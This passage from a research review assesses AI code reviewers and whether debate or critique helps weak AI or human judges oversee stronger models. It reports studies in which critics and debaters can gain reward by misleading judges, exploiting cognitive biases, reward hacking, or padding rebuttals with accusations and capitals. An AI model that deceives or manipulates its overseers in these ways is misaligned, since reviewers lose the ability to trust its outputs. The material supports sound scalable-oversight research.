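| Code reviewer for developers | OpenAI, with Codex | Trębacz and colleagues report use inside and outside the company. | Strong for use, but no evidence that its comments supply training rewards |
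| Debate | None found | The search found experiments such as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but no released model. | Moderate evidence of absence, from a limited search |

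## How does a deployed AI code reviewer work, and how well?

OpenAI's Codex reviewer reads pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared codebase, and comments on the bugs it finds. Traditionally, a colleague reads a pull request before anyone merges it into the main code. Codex starts its review when the author marks the pull request as ready. The author can then fix the bug, ask Codex to fix it, or ignore the comment.

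The Codex reviewer, launched in September 2025, can use much more information than CriticGPT, which saw only a question and one short program. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the author's description of a change with what the code does, traces the change's effects through the rest of the codebase, and runs the code and its tests. It is also a reasoning model, so it can reason about a possible problem before reporting it.

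### Why the changed lines are not enough

Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes) and sometimes a little of the surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review, but a change can break something far from the lines it touches.

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own code. One part of Codex sends a notification named "rawResponseItem/completed". Suppose a developer renames it "rawResponseItem/done" while tidying up. The diff is a single line, and the program still compiles. But Codex Cloud, another OpenAI service, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A reviewer who sees only the diff can't know this.

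Missing context also causes false alarms. In the online shop described earlier, a critic that sees only the division in `unit_price` will warn of a crash that a check in `handle_order` already prevents. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can look for that check.

Trębacz and colleagues tested AI code review on recent changes to popular open-source projects, with experienced engineers grading the comments. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it also had the repository and could run code. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

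Access to the full repository doesn't solve the whole problem, though. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as reviewers with such access. The odds of catching a bug were still about 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The reviewers seldom ran code, and even the best model did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps. Some reviewers also accepted a misleading description of the change.

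Some of the knowledge a reviewer needs isn't in the code. For example, sometimes only a few experienced colleagues remember why an odd-looking name has to stay. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a way for teams to write down this knowledge as rules in a file that the reviewer consults. With the rules, the reviewer reported 98% of the violations it was supposed to find in OpenAI's tests, compared with 58.3% without them. A large gain is unsurprising, since the reviewer previously had to infer the rules. Srikanth warns that broad rules easily create noise, and the post gives no false-alarm rate.

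### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer that can find more problems still has to select which ones to report. Trębacz and colleagues' rule, described earlier, takes the expected saving from a correct comment and subtracts the effort of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm.

Suppose that a real bug would cost the developer 60 minutes later, that checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the value falls:

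| Chance that the comment is right | Calculation | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 20 | 34 |
| 37.5% | 0.375 × 60 − 10 − 0.625 × 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 60 − 10 − 0.8 × 20 | −14 |

Setting the value to zero gives the break-even point:

break-even chance = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Here the break-even chance is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. If the bug would take ten hours to deal with instead of one, the break-even chance drops to about 5%, so the reviewer should mention a bug that serious even when it is unlikely to be real. If the problem would take only five minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes ten minutes. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a personal research notebook.

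The rule applies to one comment at a time, but a developer who has wasted an afternoon on bad comments may stop reading the good ones. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half of its comments, while another finds 60% and developers read 90%. The first leads developers to 40% of the bugs and the second to 54%. For this reason, OpenAI gave up some recall to make the comments more reliable. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a defence often fails because people find it too impractical to keep using.

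OpenAI calls its chosen balance an "opinionated guess", and developers can override it in their instructions. The rule also depends on the model realistically estimating how likely it is to be right.

A code review tool could limit noise by asking the model for a thorough list of findings, ranked by severity, and showing the developer only the top few. This may work better than encouraging the model to report only important findings, as a standard prompt does. Yang and colleagues compared the two prompts and found that asking for the ranked list improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. The models also ranked bugs well, with 89% of the known bugs they found appearing among their top three comments.

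### What OpenAI's deployment figures show

By late 2025, the reviewer was checking every change in OpenAI's internal repositories, as Trębacz said in a talk. It was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company by October 2025. Trębacz and colleagues report several measures of how people responded:

- Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.
- More than 80% of the reactions that people left on comments were positive.
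- The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes.

The figures show that many developers find the reviewer useful enough to keep using, but they are weaker evidence that its comments are right. A developer may make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing, or pass the comment to a coding agent that does whatever the comment suggests.

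In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), researchers ran GitHub's Copilot reviewer on five changes without defects, then gave its comments to two of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. Five changes is a tiny sample, but the result matters for OpenAI's 52.7% figure because authors often used Codex to help make their changes.

An ignored comment isn't necessarily wrong either, since the author may agree with it but put off the work. The figures also leave out the bugs that the reviewer missed, so a reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug each week would probably score very well.

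OpenAI also noticed that fewer merged changes needed a bug fix later. This would be better evidence because it concerns the code rather than the comments. But Trębacz and colleagues give no number, and OpenAI's coding models were also improving, which could explain the decline.

The gap between 46% and 53% is hard to interpret. OpenAI watches it because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code. The company considers the two rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on that code. The lower rate could mean that the comments on Codex's code were worse, that people care less about code they didn't write, or that they give Codex different kinds of work.

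OpenAI has kept expanding automated review in 2026. Srikanth reported in July that the number of changes proposed each week at the company had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, but still described the reviewer as an addition to tests and required approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which a second agent approves or refuses actions that a coding agent attempts outside its restricted workspace.

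### How much computing a review needs

Reviewing every change is affordable only if a review costs much less than writing the code. One reason to expect this is that a model may have to try many approaches to write a correct change, but it can reject a change after finding a single convincing failure.

Trębacz and colleagues ran a newer AI reviewer on code changes where people had confirmed an earlier AI reviewer's comments as correct. They varied the newer reviewer's token limit and counted how many of the known problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the coding model had used, it found a large share of the serious problems. A higher limit mainly helped it judge its own certainty and raise fewer false alarms. Lowering the limit reduced recall faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

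The test may be too easy because it includes only bugs that an AI reviewer had already found, and so leaves out those that such reviewers tend to overlook. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the test gives no credit for new problems a reviewer finds when it has more time.

Yang and colleagues used bugs that people had found. Raising one small model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its detection rate from 36% to 57%, at about 23 times the cost. The two experiments used different models and projects, so their results don't contradict each other, but the comparison suggests that a cheap review catches mostly bugs that are easy for AI reviewers to detect.

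### Reviewers from Anthropic and GitHub

Other developers have made different choices about cost. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slow, expensive reviewer that takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25 per review. Several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, then the system filters out false alarms in a verification step and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. InfoQ (2026) reported that some developers thought the price would put off smaller teams.

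Anthropic runs the system on nearly all of its own code changes. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, but in only 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

In one case, a customer was reworking the encryption code in TrueNAS, a storage system. The reviewer found an older bug in adjacent code that silently wiped the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A person reading only the changed lines would have had no reason to look there.

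GitHub's Copilot reviewer is cheaper to use on a large scale. By March 2026 it accounted for more than a fifth of all code reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. GitHub first aimed for thoroughness, then found that developers preferred fewer, more useful comments. Copilot now makes no comments in 29% of its reviews and averages about five comments per review.

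Like OpenAI, GitHub rebuilt its reviewer to explore the repository, and positive feedback rose by 8.1%. Switching to a stronger reasoning model raised positive feedback by another 6% but made reviews take 16% longer, which GitHub considered worthwhile. These companies sell the tools they describe, and positive feedback has the same weakness as OpenAI's figures.

### Which comments developers accept

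Three independent studies of public GitHub projects found very different acceptance rates, largely because they measured different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often somebody marked the discussion under a comment as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a reviewer's suggested replacement code ended up in the merged version.

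| Reviewer | Source | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Cynthia and colleagues | somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Cynthia and colleagues | the same | 67.2% |
| Codex | Cynthia and colleagues | the same | 54.8% |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | the author changed the code | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | Lin and colleagues | the developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% |
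| Various AI reviewers | Zhong and colleagues | the merged code used the suggested code | 16.6% |
| Human reviewers | Zhong and colleagues | the same | 56.5% |

Copilot's 72.9% doesn't mean it finds bugs better than Codex, even though both were scored on the same measure. Among the comments that developers resolved, about 89% of Codex's concerned missing or faulty functions, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented more on things like documentation, which a developer can often fix in seconds.

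Lin and colleagues' figure probably makes CodeRabbit look worse than it is. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to, but they replied to only about 9% of the roughly 333,000 comments in the projects studied. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who may simply fix the code. Anthropic's figure of under 1% is also hard to interpret, because some findings that weren't marked as incorrect may never have been checked.

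The replies show why developers reject comments. In 43.3% of the rejections, or 24% of all comments with replies, the reported problem did not exist. For example, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads successive pages of questions, but the developer explained that the server decides whether there is another page. Other comments were correct but unwelcome, such as a request for error handling in a prototype. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, so the tool was better by the end than the average suggests.

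Zhong and colleagues' low figure comes partly from a strict test, which counts a suggestion as not adopted if the developer agrees about the problem but fixes it another way. In a sample of 383 unused suggestions, 24% were unused for this reason and 28.7% because the suggested code was wrong. But AI and human reviewers faced the same test, so the gap between them is still too large to dismiss.

False alarms are also hard to count because a comment can be right about the code and still lead to the wrong verdict. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible-looking bug fixes, some of which were wrong. The models rejected correct fixes 27 times, but in 18 of those cases they pointed to a real defect that the project's official fix also had. Only one complaint was about a defect that did not occur. At one setting, the smallest model accepted 28 wrong fixes, even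 though 16 of its reviews named the defect. A person who read those 16 reviews might well have rejected the fixes, which is an advantage of written critiques over bare verdicts.

### Bugs that people missed

The most valuable review comments are about bugs that would otherwise have reached users. To measure how many such bugs AI reviewers catch, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of them before the code was merged. They had missed the other half, which the researchers traced from later fixes back to the changes that introduced them.

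The AI reviewers received the project as it had been at the time and did not know that there was a bug to find. A panel of three language models then decided whether any of a reviewer's top five comments described the known bug. The table shows three of the models tested:

| Model | Comments per review | Bugs that people had caught | Bugs that had escaped | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
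| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |

Finding 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed is impressive, and newer models are already available. Averaged over both kinds of bug, the best result rose from 47.7% with the February 2026 models to 71.9% with the July 2026 models.

Much of that improvement came from writing more comments. If only the top comment counts, the average rises from about 36% for Opus 4.6 to 42% for Opus 5. The benchmark measures recall and doesn't penalize false alarms, so it can't show whether the extra comments would have been worth a developer's time.

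Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 bugs from two very large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. That difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have been trained on the public projects, but they were not trained on the private codebases.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The estimate adds 64.2% of the remaining bugs to the 50% that people had caught, so it assumes that developers act on every correct comment and that people search as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one.

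Code changes that only an AI reviews seem to do worse, but the evidence is weak. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that, among changes written by AI agents, developers merged 45.2% of those with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. The automated reviewers included conventional security scanners as well as AI. The researchers attribute the gap to noisy comments, which they identified partly by searching for keywords. A simpler explanation is that people don't review changes that nobody wants.

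*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged changes by AI agents needed a confirmed bug fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. The study did not measure how many of those bugs a code review would have caught. Many changes by AI agents may never get an AI review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found an AI review on only 8.8% of the 2.8 million AI-agent changes it identified on GitHub, though its method misses reviewers that leave no recognisable signature.

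## Does a full debate judge better than a single critique?

In the most direct test so far, published by Elasky and colleagues in May 2026, AI judges were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a full debate than after a single critique. Most experiments that favour debate compare it with consultancy, in which nobody criticises the answer, so they can't show whether the later turns of a debate help the judge. In two other experiments that varied the later turns, a rebuttal sometimes helped, but only with judges that could not reason step by step.

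### One answer, four ways to judge it

In the May 2026 test, a strong model answered each question and then acted as critic. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. The questions were 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program works, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge could see the whole question and answer, so its disadvantage was in skill rather than information.

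Elasky and colleagues varied what else the judge saw:

1. **Answer alone.** The judge sees nothing else.
2. **Consultancy.** The answerer also defends its answer in two speeches.
3. **One critique.** The critic says whether it agrees with the answer, and why.
4. **Full debate.** After the critique, both models speak in two more rounds. They speak at the same time, so each can reply only to what the other said earlier.

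The researchers scored the judge with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct answers that receive this verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the same score for the verdict "incorrect". Suppose 60.8% of the answers are right and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

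The table shows the scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), multiplied by 100.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Questions | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
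| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on the first three pairings. Debate made no measurable difference on the last two, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

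On the three pairings where debate helped, the whole gain came from the critique. Adding it to the answer raised the judge's score by 14.0 to 18.5 points, and the later rounds moved the score by about a point in either direction. Those rounds changed 36 of 976 verdicts for the large Qwen pairing, 1 of 120 for Gemini and 7 of 119 for Claude, and the improvements and mistakes largely cancelled out. A much larger experiment might find a small benefit from the later rounds, but it would have to justify the expense. With Claude, they roughly doubled the cost of judging a puzzle, from $0.76 to $1.55.

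Debate's 14.0-point lead over consultancy with the large Qwen pairing is probably overstated. The judge was originally instructed to distrust the answerer's defence and work through an example itself before deciding. Surprisingly, this made it judge worse in consultancy, where there is no critic. With simpler instructions, its score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 after consultancy but only from 83.3 to 84.7 after debate, which cut debate's lead to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

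A reader of the June post raised another doubt, that debate might score higher on macro-F1 merely because it makes the judge's verdicts more evenly divided. The researchers answered with plain accuracy figures, which showed a smaller gain. Debate beat consultancy by 7.6 points for the large Qwen pairing, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude.

Most of the gain over consultancy came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. These mistaken approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while mistaken rejections hardly changed. Mistaken approvals are the more harmful of the two errors for training.

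### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped in the pairings that met two conditions and not in the others. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds. In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, which is the usual argument for using critics. But in the last two pairings, the judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the critic could, so the critic had nothing to add.

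One of the programming problems shows a critic helping. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure like a family tree, from n points. Each point has a size, which counts the point itself and everything below it, and the sizes have to add up to a given total. The smallest total is 2n − 1, but the program accepted any total from n upwards. On its own, the judge worked through the sample inputs from the problem statement, saw that they passed and approved the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the lower limit was wrong. The judge then worked out the limit for itself and tried three points with a total of 3, which the program would accept. The smallest total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

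The smaller gpt-oss model did the opposite on another problem. The program printed 4 for the input 0, but the right output was 1. The critic pointed to this input, although it got the program's output slightly wrong. The judge replied with a table stating that the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge approved it and reported 99% confidence.

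To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers had a Claude model review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges checked in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. Nobody compared the Claude model's labels with human ones, but a few wrong labels are unlikely to explain drops this large.

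The two conditions are a sensible hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish them. The same two pairings failed to meet both conditions, so the experiment can't show what happens when the critic is better but the judge doesn't check, or the reverse. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also can't fully separate the conditions from the models' general ability.

A further run supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues kept the large Qwen pairing's transcripts but replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic. Judging the answer alone, the new judge scored 80.1, while the weaker judge had scored 66.1. With one critique, the new judge scored 84.7, almost the same as the weaker judge with that critique, so the critique had mostly been making up for the judge's weakness. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions,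 the lead was 1.9 points, which could be chance.

### A critic with no reason to lie

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdict. In their June post, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. That seems to conflict with the high rates of checking in the paper, but they could both be true if the judges checked superficially and then usually sided with the critic. The large Qwen critic's judge had a recall of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong, although the questions the critic got wrong were probably harder too.

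A separate judge is most valuable when the critic can't be trusted, but these critics had no incentive to mislead anyone. Their instructions described a "collaborative" review in which the answerer and the critic could both win, and told the critic to agree with a reasonable solution. In Irving and colleagues' debate, by contrast, the critic wins whenever the judge rejects the answer. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments wrote that the setup sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds.

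In the experiment, extra rounds added little to an honest critique from a capable model. This is weaker evidence about a critic that has learned to win arguments, because such a critic makes more misleading objections, and rebuttals are most useful for exposing those.

The researchers also measured verdicts on finished answers and did not train any model on those verdicts. Speeches that leave the verdict unchanged could still affect what a model learns, for example by teaching it to write answers that are easier to defend. All the questions had answers that a program could check. Elasky and colleagues hope that critiques will also help with tasks such as designing experiments, but they haven't tested this.

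Results on checkable tasks can still mislead if the check is wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from an earlier form of debate. It did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either. They later attributed these results partly to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks on which the judge approved 90% of failing programs after debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a value for every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly produced ten values. The judge approved them, but the official test required nine, so the experiment counted the approval as a mistake.

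### Why beating consultancy is not enough

Experiments with human judges are more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict.

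Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After consultancy they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the smaller gap could be due to chance.

The paper reports that in consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, which is better than after a debate, but only about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Debate therefore helped by protecting judges from a lone advocate for the wrong answer. They needed someone to object, but the experiment doesn't show that the objection needed a reply, because Rahman and colleagues didn't test judges who read only one argument and one critique of it.

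Consultancy can also be a poor comparison when the judge is a model. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debate researcher Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one set of experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If a judge does this whether or not the consultant is right, and the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy will be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%, no better than chance. In a debate, the same judge hears both sides and can't believe them both, so debate will look better even if neither side makes a clever argument.

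Elasky and colleagues' June results on mathematics show how much the choice of comparison matters, even though their consultant defended its own answer:

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

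Debate beat consultancy in every row, but the judge did worse with the consultant's speeches than with the answer alone, because the speeches persuaded it to approve wrong answers. Debate improved on the answer alone only in the first row, where a single critique did at least as well. A researcher who had tested only consultancy and debate would have reported that debate worked for gpt-oss, when it only looked better because consultancy had misled the judge.

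### Text that the judge cannot see

Earlier results are mixed, partly because researchers gave judges different amounts of information. The first experiments, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, used human debaters and hard questions about long passages. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge, and debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

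The best-known positive result also came from an experiment in which the judges could not read the full text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, as the theory of debate predicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found the same pattern with debaters trained by debating themselves. Their judge, too, could see only quotations from the story.

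When the judge can't see the text, a debater can help just by quoting the right sentence. This is valuable if the judge will never read the source, for instance because it is too long, but it differs from finding a flaw in something the judge can see. CriticGPT's raters could see the whole program. A single critic with access to the story could have quoted the same sentence, so these experiments also don't show whether the later turns of a debate help.

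*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also tested judges that see everything the debaters see but are less able. It added mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. When no text was hidden from the judge, though, debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered the question alone. One possible reason, based on Elasky and colleagues' work, is that some of the debaters may have been no better than the judge at recognising a right answer, but the two studies' protocols differ too much to be sure.

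### Human judges, model judges and their biases

The October 2026 paper *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares people and models on the same material. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

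People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups that small, the rise after debate is statistically significant, but the gap of about nine points between the groups' final scores could easily be chance. The gain was larger when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence. Accuracy then rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

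Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly the level of guessing. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. In those runs, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its belief after reading good counterarguments may only be following instructions. But Gemma's accuracy fell without any such instruction. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a cheap model can't assume that debate will help the model just because it helps people.

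People have weaknesses of their own that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, slipping in logical fallacies or repeatedly returning to an early piece of information. They did this equally often for the truthful and false sides.

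The rewriting moved people's choices towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four techniques moved choices in that direction, by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few readers to confirm the effect of each one separately. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and 48% of them chose it, compared with 63% of everyone else.

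This is a real warning, but the title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but not the other's, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the original argument instead of the manipulated one. An opponent who could see the jargon or the fallacy might have pointed it out. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI models in a trial run, so the average excludes those that swayed none.

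Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap may partly reflect which stories were easier, because the experiment used only four, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If speaking order did cause the gap, that would be a serious problem for any debate with a fixed order.

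A single critique can also be long-winded, full of jargon or fallacious. To test whether a rebuttal makes such tricks less effective, the researchers would have needed some readers to judge the same manipulated arguments without one.

### Experiments that isolate the rebuttal

A fair test of the rebuttal's effect keeps the question, the answer and the critique the same, and changes only whether anyone replies to the critique. Elasky and colleagues' test and two experiments from 2026 come close to this, and the 2026 experiments are closer to training.

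In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on mathematics problems by having it play both the answerer and the critic. The critic's reward rose when a weaker AI judge rejected the answer, so this critic could gain reward by misleading the judge. In one version the judge decided right after the critique, and in another the answerer could first write a rebuttal. The rebuttal showed no advantage in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge. The critique alone had kept the judge's verdicts reliable as training went on, so there was little for a rebuttal to improve.

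The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. This time, adding a rebuttal to the critique kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer and made the answerer more accurate. The answerer trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary judge and only a critique. The answerer learned to fill its rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics.

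The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls. A weaker judge read each exchange and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers then picked the answers the judge rated highest, so they could see what kind of answer training would reward and whether it was correct.

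On programming questions, a judge that saw only the answers was easy to fool, so selecting the answers it preferred reduced accuracy. Adding a critique largely fixed this. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming questions and on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Letting the answerer think at greater length, to match the longer exchange, did not produce the same gain on either. On proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, the rebuttal made the chosen answers less accurate. The main experiment used only 28 questions, so the differences between subjects are uncertain.

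In both cases where a rebuttal helped, the judge couldn't reason step by step. Arcadia's judge had to give its verdict in a single token. Its critics also wrote without private reasoning and often listed several supposed flaws before they found a real one, so there was more for a rebuttal to correct. A weak judge doesn't seem to be enough for rebuttals to help. In Elasky and colleagues' weakest pairing, the later rounds turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, and the judge's score did not improve. The most likely explanation is that rebuttals help when the critic makes bad objections and the judge can't dismiss them on its own, but no experiment has varied both conditions at once.

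The table sorts the comparisons by whether they can show what a rebuttal adds to a critique.

| Experiment | Judges | What the researchers varied | Isolates the rebuttal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | two rounds of speeches after the critique | yes, for verdicts |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | AI | a rebuttal during training | yes, for training |
| Arcadia Alignment | AI | a rebuttal before the judge picks an answer | yes, for an imitation of training |
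| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | people and AI | debate, consultancy or no help | no |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | AI | debate, consultancy or no help | no |
| Rahman and colleagues | people and AI | debate or consultancy | no |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | people and AI | debate or consultancy, and how judges combine their verdicts | no |
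| Liu and colleagues | people | which side's speeches exploit a bias | no |

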